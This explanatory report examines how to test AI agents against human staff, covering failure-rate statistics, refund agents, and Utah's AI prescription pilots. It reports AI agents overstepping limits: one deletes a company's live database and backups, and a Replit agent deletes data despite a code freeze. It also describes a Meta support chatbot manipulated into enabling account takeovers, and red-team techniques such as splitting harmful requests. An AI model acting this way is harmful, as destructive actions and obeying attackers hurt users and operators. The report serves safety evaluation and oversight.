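If a failure occurs independently on each claim with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. A failure that occurs on average once in 5,000 claims therefore has about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of not appearing in 10,000.

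The same formula gives the highest failure rate that fits a test with no failures. If we rule out any rate that would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time, the limit is where e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05. That happens when *np* is about 3, so

upper 95% limit on *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what medical researchers call the *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, after 10,000 claims without a failure. At that rate, a retailer with 100,000 claims a year could have 30 failures annually, which would cost $12 million at $400,000 each.

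The limit is only an upper bound, so the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed seem more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule for samples of more than 30 and checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. If the retailer's log records only "approve" or "refuse", 10,000 clean claims are no evidence that the agent never emailed one customer's address to another.

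The limit is much weaker for dangerous cases, because there are few of them. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 claims include a request to change the customer's bank details, and the agent and the staff agree on all 20. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 exactly gives a limit of about 14% at 95% confidence, so the agent could still disagree with staff on as many as one such request in seven. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 20 claims is 21%.

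### Poor agreement in one group

Even failures that are common in one group can disappear in the overall rate. The refund agent's 9,600 agreements might break down like this:

| Value of claim | Claims | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 7,000 | 6,930 | 99% |
| $50 to $500 | 2,500 | 2,350 | 94% |
| Over $500 | 500 | 320 | 64% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |

The agent and the staff disagree on more than a third of the most expensive claims. The overall agreement rate hides this because those claims are only 5% of the total.

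The groups could also be customers of different ages or customers who write in different languages. A group that makes up 1% of claims can lower the overall agreement rate by at most 1 percentage point, even if the agent refuses every claim in the group that staff would approve. At 96% overall agreement on 10,000 claims, the agent could disagree with staff on every claim in a group of 400.

The retailer should report the rate for each important group, but a small group may have too few claims to rule out a high disagreement rate. By the rule of three, 30 claims in Portuguese without a disagreement are still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If the retailer runs a test at the 5% level on each of 20 groups, one group will fail on average even if the agent treats them all the same. It helps to name the groups before the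 test and to collect new claims from any group that looks bad.

### Actions the incumbent never takes

Refund staff can approve a claim, refuse it or enter an amount. An agent with access to the order database may also be able to delete it. Staff have never done this, so their decisions can't show whether the agent would.

PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its data this way in April 2026. According to Techzine, a coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it alone. It used an access token that was meant for one limited function but actually gave broad permissions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire live database and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database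 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

Fortune (2025) describes a similar case from the previous summer. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

If an agent had written the same code as a human programmer on a thousand earlier tasks, that would be very weak evidence about what it would do with a faulty credential. A shadow run can reveal dangerous calls if software logs every call the agent attempts, including blocked ones, and someone looks for kinds of call that staff never make. But the agent may attempt a dangerous call only after something unusual has gone wrong, and simulated tools may never reproduce that failure.

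### Hostile requests and the Meta support tool

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It could act on some requests itself, such as resetting a password. Most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience.

Hackers then found that they could ask Meta's chatbot to link their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account. SecurityWeek reports that they then received a password reset link and could take over any account without two-factor authentication. The Obama White House's account was among those affected, and some hackers shared videos of the method. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as occurring on 17 April, being discovered on 31 May and affecting 20,225 people. Meta thinks the real number may be lower, because some of the people who reset passwords this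 way may have owned the accounts.

Meta told the authorities that the tool "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Whether the fault was in the model or the code around it matters for the repair but not for an acceptance test, because a candidate includes its tools and permissions, and this one gave strangers access to other people's accounts.

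Suppose Meta had compared the tool with human support staff on 10,000 ordinary requests. Nearly all would have come from account owners who gave the address on file. Both the staff and the tool would have sent the link, so the agreement rate would have been close to 100%, even though only the staff had a working check on the address. User feedback has a similar weakness, because the person chatting to the tool during an attack is the hacker, not the account's owner.

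A fraudster can also make a rare failure common by triggering it deliberately, which breaks the rule of three's assumption that future cases resemble the tested ones. A stranger's email address might appear once in 100,000 honest requests, perhaps through a typing error, but Meta's total works out at about 450 accounts a day. If a test contains no hostile requests, *n* is zero for that kind of case, and the rule sets no limit on the failure rate.

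### Weighting mistakes by severity

The simplest remedy is to weight each mistake by what it costs, as in the calculation with the two payouts. This works well for common mistakes, but for rare ones the result depends heavily on luck. If a $400,000 mistake occurs once in 5,000 claims, it costs $80 per claim on average. In 14% of tests on 10,000 claims, it won't appear, and its estimated cost will be zero. In another 14%, it will appear at least four times, and the estimate will be at least $160 per claim, double the true cost.

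Some harms are hard to price, so researchers use severity grades instead. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate a safety score for agents:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent scores 0.99 whether it has minor violations in 4% of tasks or severe violations in 1%. On this scale a severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one, but a $400,000 payout costs 4,000 times as much as an ordinary $100 mistake.

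Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, partly on 26 customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but 26 tasks are too few to estimate their rate precisely. An agent that committed none on these tasks could still have a true rate as high as 11%.

AI judges also make mistakes when they assign grades. In Wang's study, a third of the answers that AI judges rated as moderate errors deserved a lower rating, compared with 14% for human raters. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI judges graded the actions of agents under attack. They matched the correct grade more than 85% of the time and agreed closely with one another. This high overall agreement hid a complete failure on attacks that escalated through a chain of actions. Those attacks should have received a grade of 6, but all three judges gave them a 4 every time.

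### Vetoes and limits on the worst losses

The separate conditions in Lonkar's test design work as *vetoes*, because a high score can't offset a failure to meet one. The retailer might use them to rule out paying more than $10,000 without approval, changing bank details without verifying who asked, and sending one customer's data to another. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Averaging safety into the score could hide the catastrophes an agent causes 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%.

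Chatrath and colleagues allow an acceptance test to include a limit on tail risk, the risk of very large losses. One measure they suggest is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. If every mistake costs $100, the worst 1% of the refund agent's claims cost $100 each. If they include the two $400,000 payouts, the average rises to $8,098, and the agent would fail a limit of $500. Like severity weights, this measure misses the payouts if neither occurs during the test, and the average is then $100 again.

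A veto is also easier to pass in a short test. An agent that makes the $400,000 mistake once in 5,000 claims has a 90% chance of passing a test on 500 claims, but only a 14% chance on 10,000. The retailer therefore has to set a minimum number of cases along with the veto. If staff make the same mistake once in 2,500 claims, a strict veto would probably reject the agent in a long test and keep staff who make the mistake twice as often. It seems fairer to compare the two rates for failures that the incumbent also commits, and to reserve the veto for failures that nobody would tolerate from either.

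### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

Requests to change bank details make up 20 of every 10,000 claims, so the retailer would have to wait for 150,000 claims to see 300 of them. It could instead take 300 from its archives. If the agent handles all of them safely, the rule of three limits its failure rate on such requests to about 1%. Since they are only 0.2% of claims, that is at most one failure in 50,000 claims, a far tighter limit than the one in 3,300 from 10,000 ordinary claims. (The 300 shouldn't count towards the overall agreement rate unless the retailer weights them down to their normal share.)

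Testing hard cases directly is also safer than extrapolating from easy ones. Wang used the models' errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors they would make on hard questions. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models.

The retailer should run each dangerous claim several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents often failed tasks they had already solved. Five runs of one claim still count as one claim in the rule of three, because they provide no information about other customers' requests.

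This method finds failures only where someone expects them. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which few people would have listed as a dangerous case.

In adversarial testing, or *red-teaming*, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the agent do harm. This covers some of what ordinary claims leave out. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five models in customer-service roles this way. Airline support was the easiest kind of service to exploit, and the most consistently effective technique was to split a harmful request into several pieces. The attacks' success varied so much between kinds of service that a model's good result on airline bookings is weak evidence about refunds.

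A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even 1,000 failed attempts don't let testers use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, because they don't choose attacks at random. The tests also have to include the software around the model. Meta's testers would have missed the bug if they had attacked the chatbot while it was connected to a simulated reset tool that checked addresses correctly.

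### Limiting what the agent may do

Some failures must be so rare that no feasible test could confirm they are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this from flights alone would take three billion hours without such an error. For these failures, making the harmful action impossible or limiting its consequences is better than estimating how often the agent will attempt it.

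With a $200 cap on each refund, the two $400,000 payouts would cost at most $400 together. The agent would be no more accurate, but its 160 mistakes would then cost $16,200, and switching to it would again save money, about $7,800.

A cap on single payments isn't enough, because 4,000 refunds of $100 also add up to $400,000. The retailer also needs a cap on the daily total, and perhaps one per customer. It should give the agent a token that can read orders but not delete them, and keep backups that the token can't access. Both precautions would have helped PocketOS. After the attacks, Meta disabled its chatbot. It also removed the code that let the chatbot reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

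These limits make the agent less useful. An assistant that can't reset passwords has to send locked-out users to a person, and staff have to spend time signing off on every large refund.

The limits have to work even when the agent ignores its instructions, as Replit's did during the freeze. Ordinary software usually enforces a cap the same way every time, so the retailer can test the $200 cap by attempting a few payments just below and above it, instead of watching thousands of claims. Someone still has to run this test, because ordinary software can also fail. Meta's address check was broken for six weeks before the company noticed.

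## What did Utah's agreement tests for AI prescribing show?

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI agent could renew prescriptions for people in the state, at first with a doctor checking each one. The agent, made by Doctronic, interviews a patient online about a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. It then either recommends a renewal or *escalates* the request to a doctor. How often doctors agree with the agent helps determine when they can stop checking every prescription in advance.

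State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah can waive its own rules for one company for a limited time through a *regulatory sandbox*. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. Doctronic's AI agent may renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

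A later agreement with the company Legion Health covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce lists conditions that require referral to a human clinician, including suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy.

### How the agents gain authority

Both agreements reduce the doctors' role in three stages. Healthesystems describes Doctronic's, and the state's fact sheet describes Legion's.

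| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Doctors review a sample | Until the contract ends | Every month |

Doctronic's contract makes agreement with doctors a benchmark but apparently sets no numerical threshold for it. The state can therefore consider how serious the disagreements are, but outsiders can't know in advance which result would count as a failure.

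The state has since changed Doctronic's first stage, which originally required only 250 prescriptions of any kind, little more than one for each drug on the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move. This is an improvement because good results on blood-pressure pills are weak evidence of good results on blood thinners.

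Doctronic's second stage is less clear. Healthesystems reports that doctors will review every decision, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will sample 10% of cases. Sampling would provide much weaker evidence of safety. If doctors reviewed 1,000 decisions and found no dangerous renewals, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of such renewals. If they reviewed only 100 of those decisions and found none, the bound would be about 3%.

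### What do 98% and 99% certify?

To get more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's agent can have at most 4 disagreements. With exactly 4, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true disagreement rate is about 3.6%. More than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests allows at most 9 disagreements, which leaves an upper limit of about 1.6%. This table shows how likely different agents are to reach each mark:

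| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 requests | Chance of passing on 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% therefore has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first mark. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then it would have sent about 30 disputed prescriptions to pharmacies, because doctors at that stage review prescriptions after they are sent.

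These figures assume the requests are independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If Legion's patients do the same, the real upper limits are higher.

Passing both marks also gives little assurance about rare dangers. If 12 of the 1,250 requests came from patients with early signs of mania, the agent could miss 4 of them, agree with doctors on every other request and still pass both.

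### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, and Fierce Healthcare reports the main figures. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9%. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 69% of its clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

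If the 69% applies to all the escalations, 1,000 requests would look like this:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Agent escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is 85%, lower than the 91% in the headlines. Doctors would have held back 258 requests, either to get more information or to handle them personally, and the agent recommended renewing 65 of these, or 25%. This 25% is the most informative figure in the table for patient safety, and neither published percentage shows it directly.

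The agent's 87 unnecessary escalations are less worrying, since at worst they usually make a patient wait. The State of Utah treats this caution as a strength in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its Medical Licensing Board. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

A tuned agent is a new candidate, so the old agent's 91% agreement rate doesn't apply to it. It would recommend renewals in some cases that the old agent escalated, and doctors thought most of the old agent's escalations were right. Suppose it recommended renewal for all 87 requests that doctors thought the old agent had escalated needlessly, but also for 30 of the 193 they thought the old agent was right to escalate. Doctors would then agree with 742 of its 837 renewal recommendations, or 89%, and the number of disputed renewals would rise from 65 to 95.

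### From 91% to 97%

When a doctor asked for more information instead of approving a renewal the agent had recommended, a second doctor reviewed that request. For every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91, and the second doctor agreed with the agent on about 6 of the other 9. So in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate based on the information the agent had gathered.

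This is a case of discrepant resolution, so the figure could only rise. A second doctor who also read the 91 approved renewals might have questioned some of them. If the second doctor had asked for more information on 9 of the 100 recommendations, including the 3 that both doctors questioned, then both would have approved 85 and at least one would have approved 97. A company that reports 97% rather than 85% has chosen the more favourable rule for counting approvals.

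The second doctor's view suggests that many of the original objections were matters of judgment and that another competent doctor might have signed, but it doesn't establish that the extra information the first doctor wanted was unnecessary. A better check would be to get that information and see whether it changed the decision. For example, if the first doctor wanted a recent kidney test before renewing a drug, someone could order the test. A normal result would support the agent, and an abnormal one would show that the first doctor was right to be cautious and the second was wrong.

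Neither figure would be likely to meet the 98% mark in Legion's contract. An agent whose true agreement rate is 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and one at 91% would pass about one time in a million. Legion's agent may do better because it covers fewer drugs, but its result will also depend on whether the state counts the first doctor's opinion or the more favourable of two opinions.

### Doctors who see the answer and work for the company

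The reviewing doctors see the agent's recommendation before they decide, so this is sighted review. This protects patients because a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but some of the agreement may come from doctors deferring to the agent.

The state could measure this effect without weakening the safeguard. For a random fifth of requests, the doctor could read the interview and record a decision before seeing the agent's. She would then see the agent's recommendation and make the final decision as usual. If doctors agreed with the agent 91% of the time when they saw its answer first, but only 80% of the time when they decided first, the state would know that the agent's answer was influencing them.

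The reviewers also work with Doctronic, which benefits if its agent advances to the next stage. This gives them a reason to approve renewals and to call escalations overly cautious. They have a reason to be careful too, because a licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription. The results don't show which pressure is stronger. The simplest solution is to have doctors with no connection to the company review a sample of the same cases.

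The state's slides for the Board defend the results by saying that clinician reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This amounts to claiming that the AI is interchangeable with a clinician, but the slides don't give the two agreement rates. The way doctors reviewed the cases also makes such a comparison easy to pass.

If each doctor would question 9 of the 100 recommended renewals, and 3 of those are the same cases, the doctors agree with each other on 88 cases (85 that both approve and 3 that both question). Each agrees with the agent on 91, which is more often than they agree with each other. But a program that recommended renewal in all 100 cases without reading them would get the same result, because every recommendation in this group is "renew". A useful comparison would need two doctors to decide independently on all the requests, including those that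 the agent escalated.

### What is missing from the file

The doctors judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered, so anything missing from it could lead the doctors and the agent to the same mistake.

In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but a pharmacy's dispensing record does not. Examples include recent laboratory results, falling blood pressure, new kidney disease and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Another example, directly relevant to Legion's pilot, is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant. A patient might not tell a chatbot any of this unprompted.

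Suppose a woman has taken a diabetes drug for years, and a blood test last month showed that her kidneys are failing, but she hasn't heard the result. The dispensing record shows regular refills, and she tells the agent she feels fine. The agent recommends renewal, the reviewing doctor approves it, and a second doctor would probably approve it too. An agreement rate can't reveal the error, however high the pass mark, because the agent and the doctors all rely on a file that doesn't include the blood test.

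The office argues that ordinary prescribing often relies on no more information than this. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so for them the alternative may be no renewal at all. The memo also cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

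This is a good argument against demanding perfection from the agent, but the office admits it isn't a complete defence. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Long-term records also matter most in chronic care, which Doctronic's pilot covers. To reduce the risk, the drug list leaves out injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The office considered requiring access to medical records but decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to provide their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but shared errors will remain hardest to find among those who decline.

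The memo also shows that safety improvements came from sources besides agreement data. Experts who review a list of drugs can identify a rare danger before it appears in any case. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised concerns about particular drugs on the list. The office then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, have since come off the list.

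### The earlier study of 500 consultations

Doctronic had already compared its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases and shared the results with Utah's regulators, according to Deseret News (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. The agreement rate depends heavily on what is compared, since two different diagnoses, such as a cold and a mild sinus infection, can lead to the same advice to rest and drink fluids.

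Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises the second figure and states that clinicians "agreed with" the AI's treatment plans. The study compared the AI's plans with the ones clinicians had made themselves, so it measured whether the plans matched, not whether either was right. The wording suggests instead that clinicians read and approved the AI's plans.

When the study's AI and clinicians gave different diagnoses, expert reviewers judged the AI's better in 36.1% of cases and the clinician's better in 9.3%, and found the two equally good in the rest. There were about 95 such cases, so the reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in roughly 34 and the clinician's in 9, a net advantage for the AI of about 5 percentage points over all 500 cases. A rule requiring 98% agreement on diagnosis would have rejected this AI, even though the reviewers favoured it.

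But the study is weak evidence about prescription renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong with a patient today, while a doctor renewing a drug has to notice what has changed since another doctor prescribed it, perhaps years ago. An AI could be very good at diagnosis and still fail to ask about a new medicine that interacts with the old one.

### The doctors' objections and the state's replies

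On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that renewals are not routine, because each requires a doctor to consider side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same point in May.

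The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it launched and that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also said it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the Board to examine the agreement rates.

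The state's reply is a convincing reason not to stop the first stage, where a doctor can block each bad renewal, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later stages, in which prescriptions go out before any doctor sees them. The safety of the first stage comes from the agent and the doctor working together, so it can't show that the agent would be safe without the doctor, particularly if the doctor is catching problems in 9% of its recommendations.

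The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, argued in a letter of 25 June that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", show that the tool is safe for independent use. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the agent misses important problems, causes medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse than others. The college also warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

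The state did have some evidence beyond agreement. In a status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk of each disagreement, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors were stopping the renewals they doubted, so few of the agent's mistakes could have harmed anyone, and the company rated only the disagreements.

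An outside red team had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely and prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. The ban on controlled substances is a strong protection because it limits what a successful attack can achieve. The point about typical users is weaker because people who attack a system aren't typical. Meta's support tool also worked well for honest account owners, but that didn't show it could resist attackers.

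### The position in late 2026

In July, doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, and Perrone reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's original term ran until October 2026. The state may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but each requires a new decision.

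Utah has expanded the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. August AI will handle refills, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health, unlike Doctronic, will issue first prescriptions, for acne creams.

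ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and its prescriptions are reviewed daily after they are issued. After that stage, only a weekly sample is reviewed. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The AI can choose only from a set of approved treatments, which limits the harm it can do but also makes agreement easier.

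The state's newer rules for such pilots fix some of the earlier problems. The office's FAQ requires two independent doctors to approve every prescription in the first stage (though ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one). This is stricter than counting a renewal as appropriate when either of two doctors accepts it, and would have lowered the share counted as appropriate from 97% to 85% in the example of 100 renewals.

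To advance, a pilot must reach at least 95% agreement and have no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy or severe acne that should always block the AI from prescribing. The agreement threshold is less strict than Legion's. With 5 disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. And if only 10 patients in a pilot have a hard stop and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients.

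Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules. Nolla's system may count as a medical device under federal law. If it does, it might need the FDA's permission no matter how well it performs in the state's tests.

The state has also begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) dates the wider use of outside evaluators to 5 October. According to the office, independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and try to break the systems' safeguards.

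Such audits can check whether a company has counted its disagreements honestly. But a log contains only what the agent asked and what the patient answered, so it wouldn't help an auditor find the woman with failing kidneys. To find her, someone has to compare a random sample of approved renewals with the patients' full medical records. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have signed contracts to test AI tools and report back. Both treat patients, so they could run this comparison on any of their own patients who consent.
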